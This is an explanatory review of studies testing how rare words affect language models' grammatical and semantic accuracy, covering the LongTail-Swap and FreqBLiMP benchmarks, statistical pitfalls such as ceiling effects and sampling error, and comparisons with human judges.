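Algayres and colleagues tested eight architectures, with one version of each trained on 10 million words and another on 100 million. All 16 models have roughly 125 to 150 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OPT and BabyLlama predict the next token. RoBERTa, LTG-BERT, LSM and MLSM fill in hidden tokens, and GPT-BERT and AntLM combine the two methods.

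The accuracy drop is a model's accuracy in the rarest frequency bin minus its accuracy in the most common one. The table gives the average drop over the eight models, the rank correlation between accuracy and frequency, and the spread ratio. The spread ratio is above 1 when the best and worst models are further apart on rare words than on common ones.

| Training text | Task | Accuracy drop (points) | Correlation with frequency | Spread ratio |
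|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million words | WordSwap (meaning) | −31.9 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| | InflectionSwap (word form) | −19.9 | 0.98 | 1.80 |
| | AgreementSwap (agreement) | −12.6 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 million words | WordSwap (meaning) | −29.1 | 1.00 | 3.80 |
| | InflectionSwap (word form) | −17.5 | 0.93 | 2.38 |
| | AgreementSwap (agreement) | −7.9 | 0.48 | 1.26 |

Rare words lower the models' accuracy far more on meaning than on agreement. For WordSwap, average accuracy rose at every step from rarer to more common words in every model, hence the correlation of 1.00. For agreement on the larger text, the correlation of 0.48 isn't statistically significant. Accuracy was 7.9 points lower for the rarest words, but it didn't fall steadily as words became rarer. Algayres and colleagues conclude that architecture, tokenization and training method affect agreement more than word frequency does.

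Accuracy on common words cannot exceed 100%, so a drop of 29.1 points means that average WordSwap accuracy on hapaxes was at most 71% for the larger text. The same calculation gives at most 68% for the smaller one. If the models had learned the answers to some hapax items and picked at random on the rest, they had learned at most about 42% of the answers for the larger text and 36% for the smaller. The scores were still significantly above the 50% expected from guessing, which surprised the team.

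GPT-BERT had the highest average at both data sizes. In *GPT or BERT*, Charpentier and Samuel (2024) trained this model both to predict the next token and to fill in hidden ones, and found that it outperformed versions trained on only one of these tasks. Exact scores for individual models need careful reading because the preprint of *LongTail-Swap* labels its two tables of them inconsistently. The table headed "10M" has a caption that gives 100 million words, and the table headed "100M" has one that gives 10 million. The headings fit the rest of the paper better. Algayres and colleagues report that a clause between the agreeing words did less harm to models trained on more text. The average score of the eight models is lower on the long version of the agreement task than on the short one, by 5 points in the table headed "100M" and by 10 points in the table headed "10M".

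If the headings are right, the models trained on 100 million words have quite different strengths. OPT averaged 89% on WordSwap and 71% on AgreementSwap, while LTG-BERT averaged 77% and 85%. Which of the two is better with uncommon words therefore depends on the task.

### Learning a word from one sentence

Algayres and colleagues offer two explanations for the better-than-chance scores on hapaxes. A model may work out a rare word from its pieces, or one adjustment during training may be enough for it to learn something useful about the word. "Mineralogy" is among the sampled hapaxes, and a tokenizer that splits off "mineral" gives the model a strong hint. The rule that removes rare forms of familiar words doesn't exclude "mineralogy", because it covers only endings such as "-s" and "-ing".

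The tokenizer experiment by Algayres and colleagues gives some evidence on both explanations. They trained OPT models from scratch with four ways of dividing text. One used single characters and another used whole words, with a vocabulary of 69,384 words for the smaller text and 131,059 for the larger. The other two used byte-pair encoding, which builds a list of tokens by repeatedly joining pieces that often appear next to each other, with lists of 16,000 and 50,000 tokens.

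BLiMP scores showed no clear order among the four tokenizers. On *LongTail-Swap*, tokenizers with smaller vocabularies had better overall scores, partly because two of its three tasks test grammar, where smaller vocabularies did clearly better. On WordSwap, which tests meaning, larger vocabularies generally did better for words that appeared more than once in the training text. A test with two tasks on meaning and one on grammar might have ranked the tokenizers differently.

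From common words to rare ones, the character-level model's accuracy fell only mildly on the grammar tasks but substantially on WordSwap, which tests meaning. This makes sense because reading characters lets a model find the "-s" on a noun it has never seen, but helps much less with meaning, since the model has to assemble "oryx" from four letters before it can connect the word with grazing.

The whole-word model doesn't split words into pieces. On hapaxes from the 100-million-word text, it fell to chance on WordSwap, while the others didn't. This suggests that, at this size, models rely largely on the pieces to handle words that appeared in only one training sentence. On the 10-million-word text, however, the whole-word model stayed above chance, so it must have learned something from single sentences.

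Algayres and colleagues think the model trained on more text forgot its hapaxes because it had more to store in the same number of parameters. Each hapax may also have come up fewer times during its training. Each training step used half a million tokens, and the learning rate took 250 steps to reach its peak, so this warm-up alone covered 125 million tokens. For a whole-word model, that is ten or more passes through the smaller text but only about one through the larger. The team stopped each run when the loss on held-out text stopped improving and doesn't report the number of passes. Training both models for the same number of passes would separate these two explanations.

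More text had the opposite effect on the eight BabyLM architectures, which all read pieces of words. In the lowest bins, models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, even though the target words had occurred equally often. More text could help by teaching the model about a word's pieces, or about the contexts in which the word appears. For example, a sentence about a grazing oryx won't teach a model much about oryxes if the model knows little about grazing.

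This comparison averages over the three tasks and tests the two groups of models on different words. A word that occurs three times in 100 million words is typically rarer than one that occurs three times in 10 million, and it may be longer and easier to break into parts. A cleaner test would use only words with the same count in both training texts and give both groups of models the same sentences.

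### Putting the training sentence back

Algayres and colleagues also tried giving the models an example from their training data. They placed a training sentence with the same target word before each WordSwap sentence. For instance, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" would follow a training sentence containing "cat", and "The boat is sleeping on the mat" would follow one containing "boat". They scored only the test sentence.

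On words that occurred one to seven times, the reminder raised accuracy for 15 of the 16 models, by 1 to 13 points. The exception was GPT-BERT trained on 100 million words, which lost 3 points. The listed gains average 5.9 points for the smaller text and 5.6 for the larger, above the averages of 4.9 and 4.8 that the paper reports. The reminder usually lowered accuracy on more common words, and on both grammar tasks it usually lowered accuracy at every frequency.

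The small models had already trained on these sentences, so the gain suggests that they can use a sentence in the prompt better than they can remember it. Large models show a similar gain when given documents about rare facts. But the small models may not have used the word at all. A training sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill makes "sleeping on the mat" more likely because both are about sleeping, whatever animal the test sentence names. Replacing "cat" with an invented word in the reminder, but not in the test sentence, would show how much of the gain comes from the topic. The choice of items also favors the method, because the "blick" filter kept only those that Llama could solve from a training sentence.

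### How a ceiling produces a high spread ratio

The spread ratios in the table are the main support for the claim that models differ more on rare words. Five of the six ratios are above 1, but that can happen because scores on common words have little room to differ. If every model scores between 90% and 100% on common words, no two scores can be more than 10 points apart, however much the models differ in ability.

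Suppose the best model scores 95% on common words and 75% on rare ones, and the worst scores 90% and 60%. The gap between them grows from 5 points to 15, so the spread ratio is 3.0. But the models differ slightly less on rare words if we compare their odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one. On common words the odds are 19 for the best model and 9 for the worst, a ratio of 2.1. On rare words they are 3 and 1.5, a ratio of 2.0.

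Statisticians usually work with the logarithm of the odds, which turns these multiples into differences:

log-odds = ln(a / (1 − a))

Here a is accuracy. The log-odds have no upper limit, so gaps near 100% aren't squeezed together.

A model can also get half the items right by guessing, and the plain log-odds don't correct for this. If a model knows a share k of the items and guesses on the rest, its accuracy a is k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1. A model with 95% accuracy then knows 90% of the items, and one with 60% accuracy knows 20%. Using k in place of a in the formula gives a third answer from the same four scores.

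| Measure | Best and worst, common words | Gap | Best and worst, rare words | Gap | Ratio of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95%, 90% | 5 points | 75%, 60% | 15 points | 3.0 |
| Log-odds | 2.94, 2.20 | 0.75 | 1.10, 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Log-odds, corrected for guessing | 2.20, 1.39 | 0.81 | 0.00, −1.39 | 1.39 | 1.71 |

The right measure depends on the purpose. Accuracy suits someone who has to fix a model's mistakes, because 15 extra mistakes per hundred take three times as much work as 5. For judging whether one model has learned rare words disproportionately well, the right measure depends on how the mistakes arise. The correction for guessing suits a model that either has learned a word or picks at random. Plain log-odds, which count 50% accuracy as zero, fit better if the model has learned a little about every word.

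*LongTail-Swap* could help to decide between these two pictures because each item has two comparisons. A model that guesses at random gets both wrong a quarter of the time. A model with weak knowledge and a strong preference for one of the two words nearly always gets one right and one wrong. The share of items on which a model got both comparisons wrong would show which picture fits better, but Algayres and colleagues report only the share of comparisons that each model got right.

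A ceiling effect could explain some of the published pattern. The spread ratio is higher with 100 million words of training text than with 10 million on all three tasks. This would happen if more text pushed scores on common words toward 100% while scores on rare words still had room to vary. The lowest ratio, 0.90, is for agreement at 10 million words, where scores were low and a ceiling could have little effect. But real differences in how well architectures learn rare words could also produce this pattern. The paper plots each model's accuracy in each bin, but its tables give only averages over the bins, so readers can't recompute the six ratios exactly on another scale.

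### Floors, and a version for spoken models

Scores can also bunch together at the bottom. When the rarest words are so hard that every model scores close to 50%, the gap between models narrows on those words and the spread ratio falls below 1.

Results from models that learn from recordings seem to show this. In *GSLM2*, Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues (2026) built a spoken version of *LongTail-Swap* for models trained on English audiobooks. The team, which includes several people who worked on the original test, counted words in transcripts of the recordings, generated new sentences and used a speech synthesizer to read them aloud. They compared three speech models with a text model trained on the transcripts. The smallest training set, 600 hours, comes to about 10 million text tokens, which is similar in size to the smaller BabyLM text.

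The scores below are averages over the frequency bins. SpidR is an earlier system that turns speech into one stream of sound units, and GSLM2 combines several streams.

| Training audio | Model | WordSwap | InflectionSwap | AgreementSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 hours | Text model | 73.5% | 80.6% | 62.2% |
| | GSLM2 | 62.4% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| | SpidR | 54.3% | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| 60,000 hours | Text model | 87.3% | 94.2% | 85.4% |
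| | GSLM2 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 69.9% |
| | SpidR | 66.4% | 65.5% | 60.7% |

With 600 hours of training, the gap between the text model and the speech models on word meaning generally grew as words became more common. This is the reverse of what Algayres and colleagues found, and a floor effect explains it well. SpidR was barely above chance on average, so the text model could lead by a wide margin only on words it had learned, mostly common ones. With 6,000 and 60,000 hours, the gap varied less across frequency bins.

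On the grammar tasks too, the spoken models had trouble with both common and rare words. Their deficit in word forms spanned the whole frequency range. In agreement, the text model led in every frequency bin at the two larger sizes, and by more at 60,000 hours than at 6,000. GSLM2 also beat the single-stream version of the same system in every bin, on every task and at every size, so a test of only common words would have ranked those two models correctly.

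These results compare a few systems of very different quality, and each size has its own test set, so they aren't enough to determine how BabyLM architectures differ. A speech synthesizer may also mispronounce a rare word that the text model reads correctly. But that would widen the gap on rare words, so it can't explain why the gap in meaning at 600 hours was wider on common words.

### Sampling error in the gap between best and worst

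Even on the right scale, the gap between best and worst contains some luck. If a model's true accuracy is p and a bin has n independent pairs, the standard error of its measured score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 0.75, the standard error is 1.4 points with 1,000 pairs and 9.7 points with 20. When Algayres and colleagues sorted BLiMP by frequency, they found exactly 20 pairs on verbs and their objects whose critical word never occurs in the larger BabyLM text. A model with a true accuracy of 75% could easily score from 56% to 94% on those. Small tests generally have this problem, and *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* treats three of BabyLM's other tests as supplementary partly because their scores appear noisier.

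*LongTail-Swap* has far more rare items, and the standard error of its combined score is below 2 points in every bin. A single task can have fewer items in a bin, and the smallest bin isn't always the one for rare words. In the 10-million-word version, AgreementSwap has 4,629 pairs for forms that never occur but only 162 in the bin for the most common words, because few words occur 512 times or more in a text that short. At 75% accuracy, the standard error in that bin is 3.4 points if each pair counts once and 2.4 if its two comparisons count separately.

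Taking the best and worst of eight models makes the problem worse by picking out the luckiest and unluckiest scores. If eight models were equally good and their errors independent, the expected gap between the highest and lowest score would be about 2.85 standard errors, or 7 to 10 points in that common agreement bin. This lowers the spread ratio by inflating its denominator, so the 0.90 for agreement is weak evidence that the gap does not widen.

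Chance can also raise the ratio when both bins are the same size, because scores near 95% vary less than scores near 60%. If eight equally good models have a true accuracy of 95% on 1,000 common pairs and 60% on 1,000 rare ones, their scores will usually differ more on the rare pairs.

| | Standard error | Expected gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| Common words, 95% | 0.69 points | 2.0 points |
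| Rare words, 60% | 1.55 points | 4.4 points |

The gap on rare words would be 2.2 times the gap on common words, even though the models don't differ at all. Real models often make mistakes on the same items, which makes the gaps smaller than in this case.

Chance alone can't explain the WordSwap result at 100 million words. The hapax bin has 2,954 pairs and the most common bin has 2,620. With that many pairs, chance would produce a gap of only about 1 to 3 points, but the models' averages on this task are 14 to 18 points apart, depending on the data size. The ratio is still sensitive to small changes because its denominator is small. For example, if 3.80 came from gaps of 19 and 5 points, changing the gap on common words by one point would give 3.17 or 4.75.

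The ratio also depends on which models are in the sample. In the per-model table headed "100M", the overall averages run from 69.6% for AntLM to 89.0% for GPT-BERT. Removing AntLM would shrink that range from 19.4 points to 13.5. The eight models don't include the 2025 winner of BabyLM's Strict-Small track, which varies the tokens it hides as training proceeds, and adding it could raise or lower the ratio. The best or worst model on common words may not be the best or worst on rare ones, so the two gaps in the ratio may come from different models. Each model was trained only once at each data size, so the gaps also include any differences due to the random starting point.

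### What survives, and how to test the rest

The accuracy drop on word meaning is well supported. It is about 30 points at both data sizes, appears in every model, and is measured on thousands of items. The wider spread in accuracy on rare words also seems real for WordSwap with the larger training text, but it may only reflect that rare words leave more room for scores to differ.

Rare words can be a more efficient way to tell models apart even when the wider spread in scores comes entirely from a ceiling, and not from larger differences in what the models know. In the earlier example, two models score 95% and 90% on common words and 75% and 60% on rare ones. With 1,000 items of each kind, the 5-point gap on common words is 4.3 times its standard error, and the 15-point gap on rare words is 7.3 times its standard error. A tester could therefore separate the two models equally reliably with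 about a third as many rare items as common ones.

The spread ratio also isn't a direct test of the original claim, which is about models with similar scores on common words. The ratio compares the extremes of the whole group, so it can be high even when the models' scores on common words perfectly predict their scores on rare ones. A direct test would predict each model's rare-word score from its common-word score, then measure how far the real scores differ from the predictions beyond what sampling error would explain. Eight models are too few to do this well. BabyLM has had many more entrants over four years, and researchers could run the same test on those trained on the official texts.

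A better analysis would use results for individual items. A researcher could fit one curve per model, relating the log-odds of a right answer to the log of the word's frequency, with an allowance for guessing. If models differ more on rare words for reasons other than a ceiling on scores, some curves will be steeper than others by more than chance allows. Resampling the items would show how much of the difference comes from the choice of test sentences, and retraining each architecture several times would show how much comes from the starting point of training.

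Better scoring could also keep a preference for one word from hiding weak knowledge. A test could add the log probabilities of the two acceptable sentences and compare the sum with that of the two unacceptable ones. Each word appears once on each side, so a constant preference would cancel out. In the earlier example, the model favors "oryx" over "cusk" by 4 points, and its knowledge of which animal grazes is worth only 1 point. The acceptable pair would score 2 points higher, so the model would get credit for that knowledge.

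## Large models on rare words, checked against human judges

The BabyLM models learned their rarest words from a few sentences. Large models' training data usually contains rare words many more times. White and Arase used *FreqBLiMP*, which has groups of common, rarer and very rare words, to test whether rare words still make large models worse at grammar.

They tested seven base models from four families: Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral. They used models with public weights because the method requires the probability of every token, which developers of closed models rarely release. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, so the strongest current models could behave differently. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

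| Base model | Common words | Rarer words | Very rare words | Change, common to very rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | −1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% | −2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% | −1.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% | −1.6 |

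Every model lost accuracy, but none lost more than 2.6 points. The larger model lost more than the smaller one in the Gemma and Qwen families and less in the Llama family, so size did not reliably reduce the loss. In the March 2026 version of the test, the smallest of three Llama models, with one billion parameters, beat the other two at every frequency level.

The gap between the best and worst model grows from 2.9 points on common words to 3.8 on very rare ones, a ratio of 1.3. A ceiling effect can't explain this, since no score is near 100% and the ratio is almost the same in log-odds. Gemma 4 31B drops from first on common words to fourth on very rare ones, and goes from 0.1 points ahead of Mistral 7B to 1.7 points behind, a difference well beyond the sampling error of scores based on 67,000 pairs. Overall, models that score similarly on common words differ only slightly more on rare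 ones here.

### Why probability can collapse while accuracy holds

The probability of the acceptable sentences fell far more than accuracy did. Their log probability dropped by an average of 2.58 per word from the most common words to the rarest. For an eight-word sentence, that is a total drop of about 20, which makes the sentence several hundred million times less probable. The margin (the log probability of the acceptable sentence minus that of the unacceptable one) averaged 2.70 on common words and 2.62 on very rare ones.

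One pair shows how this happens. The log probabilities below are invented, but the sentences come from White and Arase's March version.

| Sentence | "Irene" | Verb | "that" or "those" | Noun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irene hired that man | −9 | −8 | −4 | −3 | −24 |
| Irene hired those man | −9 | −8 | −5 | −6 | −28 |
| Irene revitalized that procurator | −9 | −14 | −4 | −15 | −42 |
| Irene revitalized those procurator | −9 | −14 | −5 | −18 | −46 |

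Replacing "hired" with the rare verb makes both sentences of the pair 6 points less probable. The drop is the same in both because the words before the verb are identical. Replacing "man" with the rare noun makes both sentences another 12 points less probable. The sentences in the rare pair are therefore 18 points less probable than those in the common pair, but the margin between the two sentences is 4 points in each pair. To pass, the model only has to assign "procurator" a lower probability after "those" than after "that", and it can do so without having learned what the word means.

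*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* derives this cancellation from a simple model of how people produce text. A writer has a message m to express, which has probability P(m), and makes a grammatical slip with a small probability ε. A grammatical sentence s gets almost all its probability from writers who express m correctly, so P(s) is roughly P(m). An ungrammatical sentence s′ arises only through a slip, so P(s′) is roughly ε × A × P(m). The factor A covers how many different slips are possible and how many neighboring messages could lead to the same error, and the derivation treats it as constant. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

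log P(s) − log P(s′) ≈ −log ε − log A

The margin no longer depends on how probable the message is, so it should be about the same for a strange message in rare words as for an ordinary one.

Comparing the probabilities of two sentences works only if both express the same message. GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Pairs with two different verbs, such as "lugged" and "lolled" in a passive, have the same weakness. If the model generally scores "lolled" 2 points higher than "lugged", it can pass only if it penalizes "lolled" by more than 2 points for having no passive. Rare words should therefore lower accuracy more in such pairs than in "that procurator".

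### Asking the model a question

Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, compared nine ways of getting a verdict from a model, and White and Arase adopted two of them alongside plain sentence probability. The template method puts each sentence after the words "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" and computes the log probability of the whole text. The yes/no method asks whether the sentence is grammatically acceptable and computes

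P_yes = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The model passes if P_yes is higher for the acceptable sentence, even if it doesn't answer both questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B scored 80.7% this way on common words. However, P_yes differed by only 0.05 on average between the two sentences, so a user who asked about both would probably get the same answer twice.

The yes/no method has an advantage for rare words because it scores the model's answer, so a word's low probability doesn't directly affect the score. Differences in token length also matter less. In Ide and colleagues' tests on BLiMP, the correlation between passing a pair and the number of extra tokens in its acceptable sentence was −0.12 for the template method and −0.02 for the yes/no method.

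The disadvantage is that the model has to understand the question. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* gives the example of a model trained on text without the word "grammatical", which could learn just as much grammar and still be unable to answer. Gemma 4 E4B seems to have a similar problem. It scored 77.3% by sentence probability but 52.9% by yes/no, which is close to guessing. White and Arase left it out of their detailed yes/no results.

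The choice of method matters most for instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests. The table shows average accuracy across the three frequency groups, with the change from common to very rare words in parentheses.

| Model | Sentence probability | Template | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, base | 77.4% (−2.6) | 80.0% (−0.9) | 81.1% (−1.6) |
| Gemma 4 31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% (−0.7) | 66.2% (+0.1) | 88.3% (−1.4) |
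| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 75.3% (−1.4) | 79.9% (−0.5) | 82.7% (−4.5) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4% (+1.7) | 81.1% (−0.6) | 85.1% (−4.5) |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base | 76.6% (−1.6) | 79.5% (−0.6) | 85.9% (−1.6) |
| Qwen2.5 72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% (−1.6) | 78.0% (−0.6) | 87.2% (−1.2) |

The instruction-tuned Gemma scores worst of the ten models by sentence probability and best by yes/no. White and Arase suggest that training on dialogue has changed how it treats a bare sentence, so that the probability no longer reflects grammar very well. The margins on very rare words support this. They average 2.58, almost the same as the base model's 2.62, but the tuned model's accuracy is only 58.3%, against 76.0% for the base model, so its margins must vary much more from one pair to the next.

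White and Arase write that instruction tuning consistently lowers accuracy measured by sentence probability. Their results show this for Gemma and Qwen but not for Llama, which gained about a point. Gemma lost almost 19 points, so much more than the others that the loss may have more to do with how Google trained that model than with instruction tuning in general.

How much rare words seem to hurt also depends on the scoring method. Averaged over the six base models that can use the yes/no question, the loss from common to very rare words is 0.8 points with the template, 1.5 by sentence probability and 2.8 by yes/no. For the instruction-tuned Llama, rare words help by 1.7 points under one method and hurt by 4.5 under another. A finding that a model is robust to rare words therefore partly reflects the scoring method. The yes/no score is clearly the better guide for a tuned model, but for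 a small base model it may mostly measure whether the model can answer questions.

### Which patterns fall and which improve

By the yes/no method, performance fell from common to very rare words on 48 of the 67 patterns and rose on the other 19. The average loss is small because large changes in both directions partly cancel out. The table gives the average over the same six base models for both methods.

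| Pattern | Example of an acceptable sentence | Sentence probability, common words | Change | Yes/no, common words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive refers to the nearer noun | Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself | 65.3% | −9.9 | 90.5% | −17.9 |
| Passive with "by" | These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman | 79.9% | −14.1 | 91.4% | −15.1 |
| Dropped object | Shysters thieve | 66.6% | −1.6 | 87.0% | −14.4 |
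| Passive without "by" | Splicers weren't readjusted | 81.3% | −9.6 | 93.5% | −13.5 |
| Verb that can take a causer | Paula closed some box | 73.3% | −0.1 | 93.1% | −9.2 |
| Reflexive matches gender | Every opa isn't slicing himself | 97.4% | −7.5 | 97.9% | −8.5 |
| Agreement across a distractor in a clause | A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes | 65.5% | +9.1 | 82.3% | +5.0 |

According to White and Arase, models extend a rule to rare words if a visible ending shows how to apply it, but not if they have to know something about the particular word. The final "-s" in "chafes" marks a singular verb whether or not the model knows the word. But the form of "loll" doesn't show that it has no passive, and the form of "bhikkhuni" doesn't show that it means a Buddhist nun and so goes with "herself".

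Reflexives are a good test because gender and number use the same construction. Choosing between "himself" and "itself" after "opa" requires knowing what the noun means, while choosing between "themselves" and "itself" after "the bambinos" requires only the plural "-s". On common words, yes/no accuracy is almost the same for gender (97.9%) and number (97.7%). On very rare words, it falls to 89.4% for gender and 95.0% for number. This fits the account well, and it is consistent with the results for the small BabyLM models, which lost much more on word meaning than on agreement.

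Irregular plurals fit less well with the idea that models rely on visible endings for agreement, which predicts that rare words should hurt agreement less with regular nouns than with irregular ones. By sentence probability, the six patterns for regular nouns lost a little over 2 points on average with rare words, while the six for irregular nouns gained almost 4. By yes/no, the regular ones hardly changed and the irregular ones gained about 2. Many rare irregular nouns may be compounds like "gasman", whose plural contains the familiar "men". The common irregular nouns may also have been unusually hard, since they can form misleading phrases such as "man bags", where a verb looks like a noun.

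White and Arase use a similar idea to explain why agreement across a distractor improved with rare words. A distractor is a noun of the opposite number that comes between the subject and its verb. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" pulls the model toward the wrong verb. The very rare version has "zombis" in that position, and "zombis have" is unfamiliar. By sentence probability, the median drop in score from such a distractor was 24.3 points with common words and 17.1 with very rare ones, and all seven base models improved. Rare words make this pattern easier by removing the misleading familiar sequence, so the gain isn't evidence of greater grammatical knowledge for rare words.

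The two scoring methods agree about passives but disagree about dropped objects. By sentence probability, accuracy on dropped objects falls only slightly, from 66.6% with common verbs to 65.0% with rare ones. But the score for common verbs is already 20 points below the yes/no score, so sentence probability may miss some of what the models know about those verbs, which would leave little room for a drop. On one pattern of omitted nouns, by contrast, Gemma 4 31B fell from 60.9% to 37.5% by sentence probability but stayed at about 92% by yes/no. The two largest yes/no gains, of 6 to 7 points on clauses with a missing subject, nearly disappear or become losses by sentence probability.

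The first pattern in the table is hard for another reason. Its unacceptable sentence, "A bhikkhuni imagines every songster edifies herself", reorders the words of the acceptable one. Ide and colleagues found that models averaged 71.6% on BLiMP patterns of this kind and 87.9% on the others. The example also shows that the evidence for a label can be thin, since the sentence is unacceptable only if a songster has to be a man.

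Large drops in score don't always separate the models. On passives without "by", the six models lost an average of 13.5 points on the yes/no measure, and the standard deviation of their losses was only 1 point. A test made up of such items would lower every model's score but leave the gaps between models almost unchanged.

### Three people judge the same sentences

A fall in accuracy could mean that the models know less about rare words or that the pairs are worse. To find out which, White and Arase had three native speakers of English judge 720 pairs. For each of 12 patterns, the judges saw 15 pairs from the original BLiMP and 15 from each of the three frequency groups. Eight of the patterns were chosen because the models' accuracy declined on them, three because it was stable, and one as an exploratory case. The instructions told the judges to ignore strange meanings and decide only which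 sentence was put together correctly, with "can't decide" as a possible answer. The judges then rated how natural the acceptable sentence sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. All three answered all 12 attention checks correctly.

The model scores in the table are yes/no averages over nine models, six base and three instruction-tuned. The last column includes only pairs for which at least two judges chose the intended sentence.

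| Patterns and words | People correct, when they decided | "Can't decide" | Naturalness | Models, all pairs | Models, supported pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining, common | 97.7% | 15.6% | 3.28 | 90.0% | 92.6% |
| Declining, rarer | 91.5% | 21.4% | 2.67 | 84.5% | 88.3% |
| Declining, very rare | 87.7% | 32.5% | 2.27 | 83.3% | 88.4% |
| Stable, common | 98.4% | 7.4% | 2.15 | 90.4% | 90.7% |
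| Stable, rarer | 97.6% | 7.4% | 2.02 | 95.6% | 96.6% |
| Stable, very rare | 98.4% | 5.2% | 2.00 | 92.8% | 92.8% |

People had trouble with the same patterns as the models. On the declining patterns, they chose correctly in about 82% of all responses with common words and 59% with very rare ones. They judged the stable sentences almost perfectly even though those sounded at least as odd, so sounding unnatural wasn't enough to cause the drop.

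Unknown vocabulary accounts for the whole rise in "can't decide" answers. The judges gave it as their reason for 1.8% of these answers on common words and 53.8% on very rare ones. Undecided answers for other reasons, such as both sentences seeming correct, made up about 15% of all responses in both groups. Sentence pairs with very rare words were apparently harder to understand but not more ambiguous in other ways.

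At least two judges preferred the sentence meant to be acceptable in 593 of the 720 pairs. In another 91 the majority chose "can't decide", in 25 the judges split three ways, and in 11 the majority preferred the sentence meant to be unacceptable. White and Arase reviewed those 11 and found no reason to reverse any. Verbs are a likely source of doubtful pairs because many have a second sense with different grammar. *BLiMP* (2019) gives the example of "boast", which usually takes no direct object but does in "The spa boasts 10 pools". One of the passives that *FreqBLiMP* labels unacceptable uses "flounced", but "flounce" can take a direct object in sewing, as in "flounce a skirt".

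Removing the doubtful pairs shrank the models' decline from 6.7 points to 4.2. Both figures are too imprecise to establish that flawed items caused about a third of the decline and rarity the rest. Each frequency group has only 120 pairs from the declining patterns, and the sentences differ between groups. The standard error of the 6.7-point decline is about 1.5 points if the nine models make independent mistakes and about 4.4 if they all fail on the same pairs.

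Panels of three judges are also an imperfect filter. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, used 348 BLiMP pairs with about 20 judges each and 1,693 Quebec French pairs with 12 judges each. They drew small panels from these judges and compared each panel's verdict with that of the remaining judges. On BLiMP, a three-person panel flagged only 46% of the pairs whose label the remaining judges didn't support, and about three-quarters of the pairs it flagged had labels they did support. Across both languages, ten open models scored 21.7 points lower on the wrongly flagged pairs than on other pairs with supported labels.

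A three-person filter therefore leaves in some bad pairs and throws out some good ones that models find hard. The bad pairs left in could make the remaining 4.2-point decline too large, and the good pairs thrown out could make it too small. White and Arase's judges could also answer "can't decide", but Tang and Qu's couldn't, so the two groups' error rates may differ. A larger panel would help more than further analysis of these 720 pairs.

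Tang and Qu tried three language models in place of human judges, who may not know rare words that a model probably does, and found a bias in favor of the models under test. The ten models under test scored 18.9 points lower on pairs that the main model filter rejected but most people accepted than on pairs the filter accepted. Removing everything the filter rejected raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while removing the same number of random pairs had no effect. The ranking of the ten models hardly changed, but filtering inflated their scores and hid some of their errors.

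### A fair comparison with people

Even on common words, human accuracy depends on whether individual answers or majority votes are scored. In the original BLiMP study, individual crowd workers chose the intended sentence 88.6% of the time, while the majority of 20 workers chose it in 96.4% of pairs. Ide and colleagues report that the model Qwen2 scored 90.2% with a combination of scoring methods, which they present as 1.6 points better than people. They describe 88.6% as the majority vote, but it is the figure for individuals, so Qwen2 beat the average crowd worker but was 6.2 points behind the majority.

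How "can't decide" answers are scored matters even more for rare words. A model has to choose, so it gets half its blind guesses right, while White and Arase leave undecided answers out of people's accuracy. If each undecided answer earned half a point, as a guess would on average, people's score on the declining patterns would fall from 90.3% with common words to 75.4% with very rare ones. The models' score fell from 90.0% to 83.3% on the same pairs. So on very rare words, people score higher than the models if undecided answers are left out, but about 8 points lower if they count as guesses.

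A large model may also have seen a rare word thousands of times when a person has read or heard it only once or twice, so unknown vocabulary is an extra obstacle for the human judges. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* argues that a fair comparison needn't use the same procedure for both groups, because the same procedure can make the task harder for only one of them.

How to treat judges who don't know the words depends on the purpose of the comparison. An editor deciding whether to trust a model with an article on Buddhist monasticism needs to know how it compares with people as they are, so the forced-choice score, including guesses, is appropriate. If the purpose is to compare knowledge of grammar, the judges should learn the words before the test. A definition is enough for gender, since anyone who learns that an opa is a grandfather can apply the ordinary rule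 for "himself". It isn't enough for verbs, because "respond" and "answer" mean nearly the same thing but only "answer" has a passive with a person as its subject. Judges would need example sentences, which could reveal the correct choice. There may be no clean way to separate grammar from vocabulary for these verb patterns, in people or in models.

### What word combinations rule out

Models might also pass familiar pairs because they have memorized the phrases, and fail pairs whose phrases are new. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) had already criticized BLiMP for its implausible sentences, and rare words make the problem worse. White and Arase scored each sentence using their corpus counts of linked words, such as a verb and its object. The score is the average of log(1 + number of documents containing the combination) across the sentence's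 combinations.

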